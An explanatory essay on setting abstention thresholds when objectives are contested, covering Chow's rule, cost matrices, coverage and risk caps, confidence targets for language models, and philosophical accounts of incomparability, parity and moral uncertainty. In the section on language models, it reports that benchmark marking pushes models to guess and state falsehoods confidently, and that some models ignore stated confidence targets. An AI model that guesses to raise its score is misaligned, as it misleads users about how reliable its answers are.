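# Setting abstention thresholds when the objective is contested or ill-defined

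## What is an abstention threshold, and where does its number come from?

An abstention threshold is the value of some measured quantity, usually a probability, at which a decision procedure switches between deciding a case and declining to decide it. For example, a diagnostic program with a threshold of 95 per cent reports a tumour as benign or malignant only when it assigns that answer a probability of at least 95 per cent, and otherwise sends the scan to a doctor. People use such thresholds too, though they seldom put a figure on them. A family doctor treats some patients on the spot and refers others to a specialist. The theory of where to set the threshold developed in statistics and engineering, but the choice is also partly ethical, because it depends on how bad the various mistakes are, and people do not always agree about that.

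To abstain is to decline to choose among the options in a case. To defer is to abstain and pass the case to someone else, to a later time or to a default outcome, which is whatever happens if nobody decides. A procedure's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, so a program that classifies 90 of every 100 scans and defers the other ten has 90 per cent coverage. The objective is what a decision should achieve, stated precisely enough to rank the options.

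*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of software that can decline to answer, starts from questions with a fixed list of answers. For example, "Is this tumour malignant or benign?" has two. An ordinary classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) must return one of them. An abstaining classifier can also return one output that is not on the list, such as "I do not know".

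Schuster separates two reasons for that output. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that more than one answer fits it. For example, a tumour's measurements may fall in a region where the program's training examples include both malignant and benign tumours. Or a case may be unfamiliar, unlike anything in the training examples. A dog-breed classifier that receives a picture of a cat has no right answer to choose. If it receives a picture of a dog in the snow after training only on summer pictures, the right answer is among its options, but any guess is unreliable.

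Unfamiliar and ambiguous cases call for different tests. To detect an unfamiliar tumour, a program needs only the measurements of earlier tumours, and the threshold is a distance from them. To detect an ambiguous one, it also needs a record of which earlier tumours were malignant, and the threshold is normally a probability. A probability threshold alone will miss some unfamiliar cases, since a classifier that can only choose among dog breeds may assign most of the probability to one breed when shown a cat. The classical theory deals with ambiguity. It assumes that the probabilities are sound and derives decisions from them.

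### Chow's rule

The standard result goes back to C. K. Chow, who published on the subject in 1957 and 1970. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rule for "rejecting" cases, the engineering term for abstaining, and related the rejection rate to the error rate.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c. Suppose the best available answer to a case is right with probability p. Anyone who gives that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering (the average over many such cases) is 1 − p. Abstaining costs c every time. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

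1 − p ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c.

If c is 0.2, so that five abstentions count as much as one error, the procedure should answer when its confidence is at least 80 per cent. Halving the penalty for abstaining raises the threshold to 90 per cent. When confidence is exactly 1 − c, answering and abstaining carry the same expected penalty, so either is acceptable.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out the rule's two cut-offs for a yes-or-no question, which depend on the penalty for abstaining, c. The rule answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the rule answers "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The range in which it abstains shrinks as c rises. One of the two answers is always at least 50% likely to be right,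 so the average penalty for guessing the likelier answer is never more than one half. Jiang (2026) points out in *Answer or Abstain* that the rule therefore never abstains once c reaches one half. With four equally likely answers, the average penalty for guessing is 0.75, so abstaining can be better even when c is above one half.

The rule depends on the probability p, which we estimate from evidence and can improve with better scans or more data. It also depends on c, which is a judgement about how bad an abstention is compared with an error. We can't determine from data about tumours how many referrals are worth making to avoid one wrong diagnosis.

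### Unequal harms

Mistakes are rarely all equally bad, but the rule extends easily to unequal losses. As *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it, the rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least c, whatever losses go into the expectation. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, sets out the losses in a cost matrix, a table with one loss for every pairing of a true state and an action. In Ferrer's example of a brain scan, there are two states, tumour and no tumour, but three actions: operate, send the patient home, or do more tests.

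Take a simple case of this kind, with invented numbers. A clinic can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or refer the patient to a specialist. Treating someone who does not have the disease costs 2. Failing to treat someone who does costs 10. A referral costs 1 either way, and the right action costs nothing. If the probability of disease is p, the expected costs are:

- withhold: 10p
- refer: 1
- treat: 2(1 − p)

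Withholding has the lowest expected loss when 10p is at most 1, which means up to p = 0.1. Treating has the lowest expected loss when 2(1 − p) is at most 1, which means from p = 0.5 upward. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the clinic should refer.

Someone else might consider a missed disease only twice as bad as a needless treatment, and count it as 4. The expected harm of withholding treatment is then 4p, which reaches 1 at p = 0.25, so the lower threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while the upper one stays where it was. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of disease, whom the clinic would have referred, now goes home untreated. The scan, disease, treatment and specialist are the same, and the decision changes only because of the weighting, which is how much one harm or good counts against another.

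The price of the referral matters just as much:

| Needless treatment | Missed disease | Referral | Withhold | Refer | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | up to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | from 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | up to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | from 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | up to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.25 | from 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | up to 0.17 | never | from 0.17 |

Raising the penalty for a referral from 1 to 1.5 shrinks the range of probabilities that lead to referral from a width of 0.4 to 0.1. At 2, the range disappears. Multiplying every penalty by the same factor leaves the thresholds unchanged, so they depend on two ratios: how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed disease, and how many referrals are as bad as one needless treatment.

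Ferrer says that the ratios depend heavily on the application and that designers should usually settle them with experts in the task. This is sensible, but expertise is only part of what's needed. An oncologist can describe what follows from a missed tumour and from an unnecessary operation, but knowledge of oncology doesn't establish whether a missed tumour is as bad as two unnecessary operations or five.

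Leaving out the costs doesn't avoid the question. Ferrer shows that some of the most common measures of a classifier's performance are expected costs, with a cost for each error already built in. Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. "Balanced" accuracy, which many researchers prefer when one category is rare, weights each error in inverse proportion to how common the true category is. For a disease that affects one person in 100, it counts a missed case as 99 times worse than a false alarm. That ratio may be right, but it comes from the prevalence of the disease, which has no bearing on how much harm a missed case does.

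### A price, a cap or a floor

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways of stating the problem, two of which do not require the designer to set a penalty for abstaining. They offer these alternatives because a penalty is hard to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different physical units. For instance, a missed tumour might shorten a patient's life by years, while a referral might take hours of a specialist's time.

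The first formulation, Chow's, assigns a cost to abstaining and minimises the total expected cost. The second decides as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk, the average loss on the cases decided, at or below a target. The third minimises selective risk while deciding at least a given share of the cases, called the coverage floor. Schuster mentions a common version of this, a system that always declines the most uncertain tenth of its cases and so has a coverage floor of 90 per cent.

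Franc and colleagues prove that all three have optimal solutions of the same form. Each case has a risk, which is the expected loss from the best available answer. The optimal procedure answers cases whose risk is below some threshold and abstains on those above it. For cases exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random between answering and abstaining.

Suppose a procedure decides a case with a risk of 0.3 and abstains on an equally common case with a risk of 0.1. If it swapped the two, coverage would stay the same and the average loss would fall. So whatever the cap or floor, a procedure does best to decide cases in order of risk, safest first, and only the stopping point remains to be set. With a stated penalty for abstaining, it stops when the next case's risk would exceed that penalty. With a floor on coverage, it stops when it has decided enough cases to meet the floor.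 With a cap on average loss, it stops when one more case would push the average over the cap.

Suppose ten equally common kinds of case have risks of error of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.15 for an abstention, the procedure decides the first six kinds. Their average risk is 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent cap on average risk selects the same six, as does a coverage floor of 60 per cent. The cap is not itself the threshold, because the easy cases lower the average and the procedure can still decide cases with a 10 per cent risk of error. If the cap were 8 per cent, the procedure would decide the first seven kinds and, to reach the cap, about 27 per cent of the eighth, chosen at random. Franc and colleagues note that when risks are continuous, hardly any cases lie exactly on the boundary, so this random choice is usually unnecessary.

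Each formulation needs a number that the mathematics cannot provide, whether that is the penalty for abstaining, the cap or the floor. In the example, a 5 per cent cap leads to the same decisions as setting the penalty for an abstention at between 0.10 and 0.20 of the penalty for an error, so choosing the cap implies a penalty in that range even if nobody states one.

The abstention cost implied by a cap or a floor also shifts with the caseload, so whether one patient's case is decided depends on which other patients are in the queue. Suppose another clinic takes over the three easiest kinds of case. A procedure with an abstention cost of 0.15 still decides the cases with a 10 per cent risk and hands on those with a 20 per cent risk. A procedure with a 60 per cent floor must now decide all the 20 per cent cases and some of the 30 per cent ones. A procedure with a 5 per cent cap can decide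 nothing, because its safest remaining case has a 6 per cent risk.

With a cap or a floor, the designer doesn't have to assign a loss to abstaining, but still has to assign losses to the errors, such as the 10 and the 2. Selective risk is an average of losses, and averaging a missed disease with a needless treatment requires deciding how the two compare.

### Confidence targets for language models

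The same arithmetic has recently come into use for AI language models, which are prone to "hallucination", or stating plausible falsehoods confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this partly to marking schemes. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but never lose one, so a developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses.

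Their remedy is to print a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Multiply this by 1 − t, which is positive and so cannot change the sign, and it becomes p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which is just p − t. Answering beats abstaining exactly when p exceeds t. The multiplied version is a scoring rule in its own right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses it: 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one, nothing for abstaining.

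A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2), and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. A target of 0 means no penalty, as in ordinary marking, where guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite human exams that have deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT. Ferrer describes a related measure in medicine, "net benefit", which counts the cases a test detects and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by the same ratio, p/(1 − p), where the analyst chooses p.

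This is Chow's rule again. At a target of 0.75, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 points less, so the loss from abstaining is a quarter of the loss from an error. Jiang shows that, in general, a target of t is equivalent to an abstention loss of c = 1 − t, where the loss from an error is 1.

The choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions without stating any penalty for errors. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. The order reverses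 at a penalty of about 0.08 points, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 8 per cent. Ranking the two models therefore implies a view on whether the threshold should be above or below that figure.

Stating the target openly lets a system adjust to the penalty, at least in principle, and prevents complaints about a hidden marking scheme. Despite this incentive, a model may misjudge its own chance of being right or ignore the target, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found with several small open models.

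Someone still has to choose an open target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the user picks it and types it into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They think the targets for a benchmark may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". That is reasonable for a test meant to show how a model behaves across a range of penalties, but not for use in a clinic. They note in their 2026 paper that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and they call the true value of a response "context specific and subjective".

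The same paper notes that OpenAI's published specification for its models gives only a ranking: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. A ranking is easy to agree on but nearly useless for setting a threshold, because every target strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with it. The ranking allows a model to answer whenever it is at least 1 per cent sure, or only when it is at least 99 per cent sure.

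### When nobody can supply the number

Two people can agree that the patient described earlier has a 20 per cent chance of disease and still disagree about whether to refer, even when the case is familiar and no further test is available. One counts a missed disease as 10 and would refer. The other counts it as 4 and would send the patient home. More evidence about the patient will not resolve this, because they disagree about how bad a missed disease is. A single doctor faces much the same difficulty if he or she cannot decide between 10 and 4, or doubts that the two harms can be put on one scale at all.

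If the clinic refers the case because it is contested, it sides with the first person, even if both people agree on the loss from referral, which they may not. On the second person's weighting, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.8 and referral has a loss of 1, so referral is a small mistake. Chow's rule cannot settle the disagreement because it takes the losses as inputs. A cap on error needs the same weighting to calculate the average error, and a floor on coverage needs it to rank the cases by risk. The open problem is what should determine the threshold when any choice of these numbers would be contested.

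## In what ways can an objective be contested or ill-defined?

The two people in the clinic agreed about the patient but disagreed about how bad it is to miss a disease. This is one of five ways a decision can lack an agreed and precise objective. In some of them, more evidence or a clearer definition would remove the difficulty, so it makes sense to put the case off until someone can supply it, but in others neither would help.

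### Five situations

A poor proxy is the easiest of these problems to fix. People agree on what they value, but the procedure measures something else. Suppose a health service wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients and ranks them by what their care cost last year. Someone who is very ill but rarely manages to see a doctor ranks low because their care cost little. The service can find the mismatch by, for instance, comparing costs with the results of medical examinations, and can correct it by using a better measure.

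An objective may instead rest on a vague concept. A hospital rule that doctors should continue treatment while it is "of benefit" is clear for a patient who will recover, but unclear for one whom a ventilator would keep alive, unconscious, for another month. The staff cannot find out from further scans whether that month is a benefit. The hospital could settle the question by stipulating that benefit requires some prospect of regaining consciousness. But people who think that life itself is a benefit would reject this definition, so clarifying a vague objective can turn it into a contested one.

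Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, find the same problem with the word "safety". They argue that every AI system needs an agreed definition of what safety means for it, but some proposals locate safety in the technical design, others in the conditions of operation or the experience of users. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has not yet learned something about its surroundings that it needs to behave well, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no standard or consensus to learn. More data can reduce the uncertainty, but for indeterminacy they prescribe deliberation with the people affected, who must be able to express dissent, because mathematics alone cannot supply the missing standard. Indeterminacy includes more than vagueness, since a group can fail to agree on a standard of safety even when every candidate is precise.

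Moral uncertainty is one agent's uncertainty about which moral view is correct. A doctor may know that a patient with dementia once signed a refusal of antibiotics and now seems to enjoy life, but still be unsure which should count for more. Neither a test nor a tighter definition of "refusal" will settle this, though moral argument might. Several theories describe how the doctor should act while still unsure, for example by weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be true.

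People who disagree about values may each be quite certain. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes research on how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it costs more, and the longer journey puts the organ at risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies on American records and compared them on measures including total deaths, variation in access between regions and distance travelled. They could then discard any policy that did worse than another on some measures and better on none. Choosing between the remaining policies meant doing better on some measures and worse on others, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers. The evidence narrowed the dispute, but more evidence would not reconcile people who value regional equality differently.

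Finally, one person with settled values and all the relevant facts may find that neither option is better. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives the example of a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. The patient might judge that neither is less painful, but also that they are not equally painful. If that judgement is sound, neither evidence nor a definition would help the patient choose.

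### Why many values can still allow a ranking

The usual explanation for such cases is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, observed in the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that once people agree on ends, only technical questions remain. He doubted that reason would bring them to agree. He believed that "the ends of men are many" and that some of them are incompatible in principle. If so, even perfectly rational people would have to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. Berlin was attacking the view that the ends of all rational beings fit into one harmonious pattern, so that all conflict comes from somebody's irrationality, and those who see the pattern may force it on those who do not.

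Two ends can be incompatible but still comparable. A hospital with one free bed cannot admit two patients, but one of them may plainly need the bed more. On the usual definition, two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers call such options "incommensurable", but Chang reserves that word for things with no common unit of measurement.

Particular options can be ranked even when the values behind them differ in kind. Chang points out that no unit measures both the pleasure of apple pie and the worth of a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, agree that value pluralism alone does not make options incomparable. They add that someone who believes in only one value, such as pleasure, might still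 face incomparable options if pleasures differ in quality as well as amount.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes Berlin's view to imply that no correct weights exist for values such as free expression and user safety in content moderation. A system that has to pick one policy must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. This is a fair description of difficult cases but not of easy ones. A moderator needs no exact weighting, for example, to delete a credible death threat or to leave a recipe alone. Even if no single set of weights is correct, many are clearly wrong, and the reasonable ones will often recommend the same action.

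### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. If the options were equal, the improved one would now be better than the other. Joseph Raz applied this test to a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. A slightly higher salary would improve the legal career, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one, which suggests that the two original careers were not exactly equal.

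Chang named this the small-improvement argument and set it out in steps. Here, A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a higher salary, and B is the musical career.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
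5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Every step must compare the options in the same respect, which here is how good each is as a career. Otherwise someone could "improve" the legal career by adding a benefit irrelevant to the comparison. The patient's choice between pains can pass the same test. A year of headache shortened by one day is better than a full year, but the patient may still not think it better than the week of severe pain.

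Thresholds derived from expected losses cannot represent this. In the clinic described earlier, withholding treatment and referring the patient are equally good when the probability of disease is exactly 0.1, and the slightest increase makes referral better. This must happen whenever each option is assigned a number, because raising one of two equal numbers makes them unequal. With the two careers, however, a range of improvements does not change the judgement. A procedure that scores both careers will rank one above the other throughout that range, except at the single point where the scores are equal.

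Wang calls this the identification problem. Designers of an AI agent with several goals commonly give each goal a weight and add up the weighted scores. A driverless car's software, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. The software can rate two paths as equal but never as incomparable. The other common method, used in the liver research, is to list every option that no other option beats on every goal. That list does not separate incomparable options from equal ones, and it can even include an option that is obviously worse overall. In Wang's example, the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and the cake stays on the list because it offers something the alternative does not.

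Wang exempts language models from this argument, reasoning that they predict what a decision-maker would say rather than weigh objectives of their own. This exemption covers many of the systems that people now call agents. But Wang finds no study showing that a language model can tell incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones.

### Parity and the coin

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it makes the careers incomparable. That would follow only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only ways two things can compare. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equally good. When one option is better, the difference between them has a size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours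 neither. Chang expects parity between options that have very different qualities but are roughly similar in overall value.

As Andersson and Hsieh describe it, Chang's argument that such options are comparable starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small difference of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo.

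Chang's argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing them all does. The philosopher Luke Elson objects that her argument, like the puzzle, depends on vagueness. Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that the objection works only if "comparable" can be vague while "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all precise. She finds that implausible, because to be comparable is just to stand in some such relation. Andersson objects instead that her principle about small differences assumes what she needs to prove. Chang answers that the principle holds only in some cases, that she thinks this is one of them, and that she can only urge readers to think such cases through for themselves.

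In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that it is always permissible to flip a coin when the chooser is uncertain which option is better, when the options are incomparable, or when a vague concept makes it indeterminate what to choose. In a hard choice, her term for a choice between options on a par, flipping a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning that nothing in how the options relate to each other would justify it, though an outside reason such as saving time might. She therefore wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, as a new way of keeping a human in the loop.

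The part about uncertainty applies only to someone who has no idea which of two options is better. Someone who is 80 per cent sure has a reason to choose the option that is probably better, and someone who could easily find out has a reason to do that first.

Chang argues that people facing a hard choice should commit to an option rather than flip a coin. By putting their will behind some feature of that option, such as the financial security of a legal career, they can give themselves a reason they did not have before. *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and Is Ethics a Waste of Time* (2018) applies this view to medical decisions in which the relief of suffering, support for life and the rights of parents conflict. On this view, those who decide should deliberate hard and commit to caring more about some of these values, rather than leave the decision to chance.

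The ban on flipping a coin is the least convincing part of the theory. In *Hard Choices*, Chang also counts it as rational to "drift" into one of two options on a par, for instance by becoming a lawyer because it is the path of least resistance. It is hard to see why drifting should be acceptable if flipping a coin is not. Wang agrees that a coin seems out of place in a grave decision but thinks it entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, which can also be a hard choice. This suggests that when flipping a coin is wrong, it is wrong because of how much is at stake.

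A machine that recognised hard choices would also face what Wang calls the resolution problem. People can often settle such a choice by rethinking their priorities until they prefer one option. No known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in that way, and Wang doubts that it would be safe to let it do so. The agent must therefore choose arbitrarily or defer to a human, and deferring is not always possible. For example, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice in traffic to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat its purpose.

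### Vagueness or ignorance?

John Broome thinks we can explain all this without a fourth relation. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre in wartime France who could either stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. Leaving is clearly better than staying if the escape would be safe and useful, and clearly worse if it would be nearly hopeless. For many versions of the escape in between, Broome says, it is vague which is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. There are several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and a comparison is definitely true only if it is true on all of them.

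A slightly safer route may leave the student in the vague zone, so a small improvement may fail to settle the matter. Espinoza (2008) therefore objects, in *The Small Improvement Argument*, that the small-improvement argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Chang concedes that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

Broome's main argument concerns a pair of choices. On Monday the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays. On Tuesday, when only a more dangerous route remains, he changes his mind and leaves, so he ends up with something worse than he could have had. If staying and leaving are incomparable or on a par, he may have done nothing wrong on either day. On Broome's account he definitely made a mistake on one of the days, though there may be no answer to which. However we make "better" precise, either the safer route was better than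 staying, and Monday's choice was wrong, or staying was at least as good as the safer route and therefore better than the dangerous one, and Tuesday's choice was wrong.

Chang replies that people should be free to change direction, even when they lose something by it, and that hard choices give them this freedom. That is plausible for someone choosing a career, but less attractive when a hospital refuses a patient one operation, agrees to a worse version of it a week later, and both decisions count as reasonable.

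Her other reply is stronger. We can settle whether a man is bald by stipulating how many hairs count as bald, but if we stipulate that investment banking is a better career than interior design, people will go on asking which is better. "Benefit" in the ventilator case looks more like "better career" than "bald", because even after the hospital defines the word, its staff will still wonder whether they ought to keep the patient alive.

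Broome has also had to weaken an earlier formal argument. It relied on his collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome accepts a counterexample that Elson found, but he suspects that the principle holds in ordinary cases and still counts it as some evidence for his view.

A minority of philosophers think that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Chang replies with cases where a person's own judgement is authoritative. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and may still find neither tastier after adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely better than it was. It is hard to believe that this person is missing a fact about which tastes better to them. Her example of a patient choosing between a week of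 one pain and a year of another is less convincing, because the patient has to predict how each will feel and could be wrong.

The reason for deferring a case differs across the three accounts. If the problem is ignorance, the case should go to someone who knows more, or wait until somebody does. If the rule is vague, the case should go to someone with the authority to make it precise. If the options are on a par, no expert has the answer, and the decision belongs to whoever is entitled to make the commitment, who in the example of the two pains is the patient.

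### What would "95 per cent sure" mean?

High confidence in the facts does not settle such cases on any of these accounts. Wang points out that Sartre's student might have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, and still have found the choice hard. Wang also imagines ethics experts who agree, with full certainty, on which values matter and how to combine them in general, and who also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. Some of their choices remain hard even without any uncertainty or disagreement.

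This is a problem for any threshold on the probability of being correct. In Chow's rule, p is the probability that the answer is right. That has a definite meaning for a tumour, because a biopsy can show whether the program was right, and over many cases its makers can check whether answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 per cent of the time. No test can show whether the patient should have chosen the week of severe pain. If the two pains are on a par, "the week is better" and "the year is better" are both false, so neither can be probably correct, however good the evidence. If it is vague which is better, neither statement is definitely true. When two people disagree about values, each can work out a probability by their own standard, and the two probabilities may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

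A program will output a confidence figure even when its objective is contested. If it was trained on doctors' decisions, the figure estimates what doctors would decide. Suppose 60 of every 100 doctors would treat a certain kind of patient. A well-trained program reports 60 per cent and, with a threshold of 95 per cent, abstains, even if it has predicted the patient's future and the doctors' opinions perfectly. If 97 of every 100 would treat, the program decides, but the doctors' agreement does not prove that they have weighed the patient's interests correctly.

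Wang makes a similar point about entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. An even spread may come from ignorance, from two equally good options or from a hard choice, and entropy does not distinguish these causes. Records of human choices are ambiguous in the same way. A program cannot infer from someone's trip to Lisbon whether that person preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it after thinking it over.

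With a poor proxy, the probability is meaningful but measures something other than the objective. The health service's software may give a 97 per cent probability that a patient will cost little, but that is not a reliable guide to how ill the patient is. A probability of being correct comes closest to its ordinary meaning under moral uncertainty. If one moral view really is correct, the doctor who is unsure about the refusal of antibiotics can be more or less confident of having found it.

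## Can rival values be combined so that an ordinary threshold works?

The doctor who is unsure whether to honour an old refusal of antibiotics could abstain. The main alternative is to combine the rival moral views into a single objective, giving more weight to those more likely to be correct, and then apply Chow's rule as if everyone had agreed on that objective. If this works, a procedure needs no separate threshold for uncertainty about values.

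In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a default rule for combining rival values, which is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons to choose it according to that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence (degree of belief) in each.

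MacAskill and colleagues argue from how we ordinarily treat uncertainty about facts. We can be unsure about biology or necessary truths, and the same theory of rational choice covers both kinds of uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

In one of their examples, Susan has three ways of using a medicine and is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. Expected choiceworthiness favours B, which seems sensible even though Susan is certain that B is not the right choice. A threshold on expected loss can select B, which a threshold on the probability of being right could never do. The approach therefore fits the version of Chow's rule that allows for unequal harms.

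### The problem of a common scale

To take an average across theories, we need their scores in the same units. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, and must choose between A and B:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.6) | Theory 2 (0.4) | Average of raw scores | Average after rescaling each theory from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.4 |

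On the raw scores, B wins by 8.8 to 6, because it is nearly as good as A on theory 1 and far better on theory 2. If we rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though the credences and each theory's ranking of the options are the same.

The choice of scale also affects whether the procedure abstains. Suppose an option's loss on each theory is its shortfall from that theory's best option, and the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the largest possible loss. On the raw scores, B has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the loss of 2 from abstaining, so the procedure chooses B. On the rescaled scores, A is the better option, but its expected loss of 0.4 is greater than the loss of 0.2 from abstaining, so the procedure abstains.

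Choosing between the scales would be easy if moral theories shared a unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training software agents, finds no clear way to put theories as different as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics on one scale. In its simplest example, one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", so the second theory's numbers are a million times larger and will outweigh the first's.

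Even closely related theories may lack a common unit. Utilitarianism counts every gain in well-being equally, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate between the theories depends on which person is saved. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a drug that gives nine more years of life and a version of prioritarianism that scores a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if the scales are matched using the 16-year-old, and about 17 if they are matched using the 64-year-old.

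### Which rescaling rule?

The rule that rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 comes from the philosopher Ted Lockhart. When there are only two options, it discards all information about how much is at stake, because any disagreement becomes 1 against 0 and the more credible theory wins. When there are three, an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other two wins. For example, adding an option C that scores 0 on both theories in the table changes Theory 1's rescaled scores to 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, and B now beats A by 0.88 to 0.6.

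MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise each theory's variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. They want equally credible theories to have "equal say", and show that Lockhart's rule can fail to provide it. Suppose Sophie has a 1 per cent credence in a theory that sorts all actions into forbidden and permitted, and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. Under Lockhart's rule, the first theory's objection to lying counts as much as the utilitarian objection to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, so Sophie must not lie. Equalising the variance shrinks the first theory's gap between forbidden and permitted, because that theory puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other.

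They also offer two general arguments for giving theories equal variance. The first is that a theory that scores all options the same has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores lie from the nearest uniform set. That distance depends only on the spread of the scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. A small increase in credence in any theory should improve the decision by the same expected amount, measured by that theory's own scores, and this happens only when the theories have equal variance.

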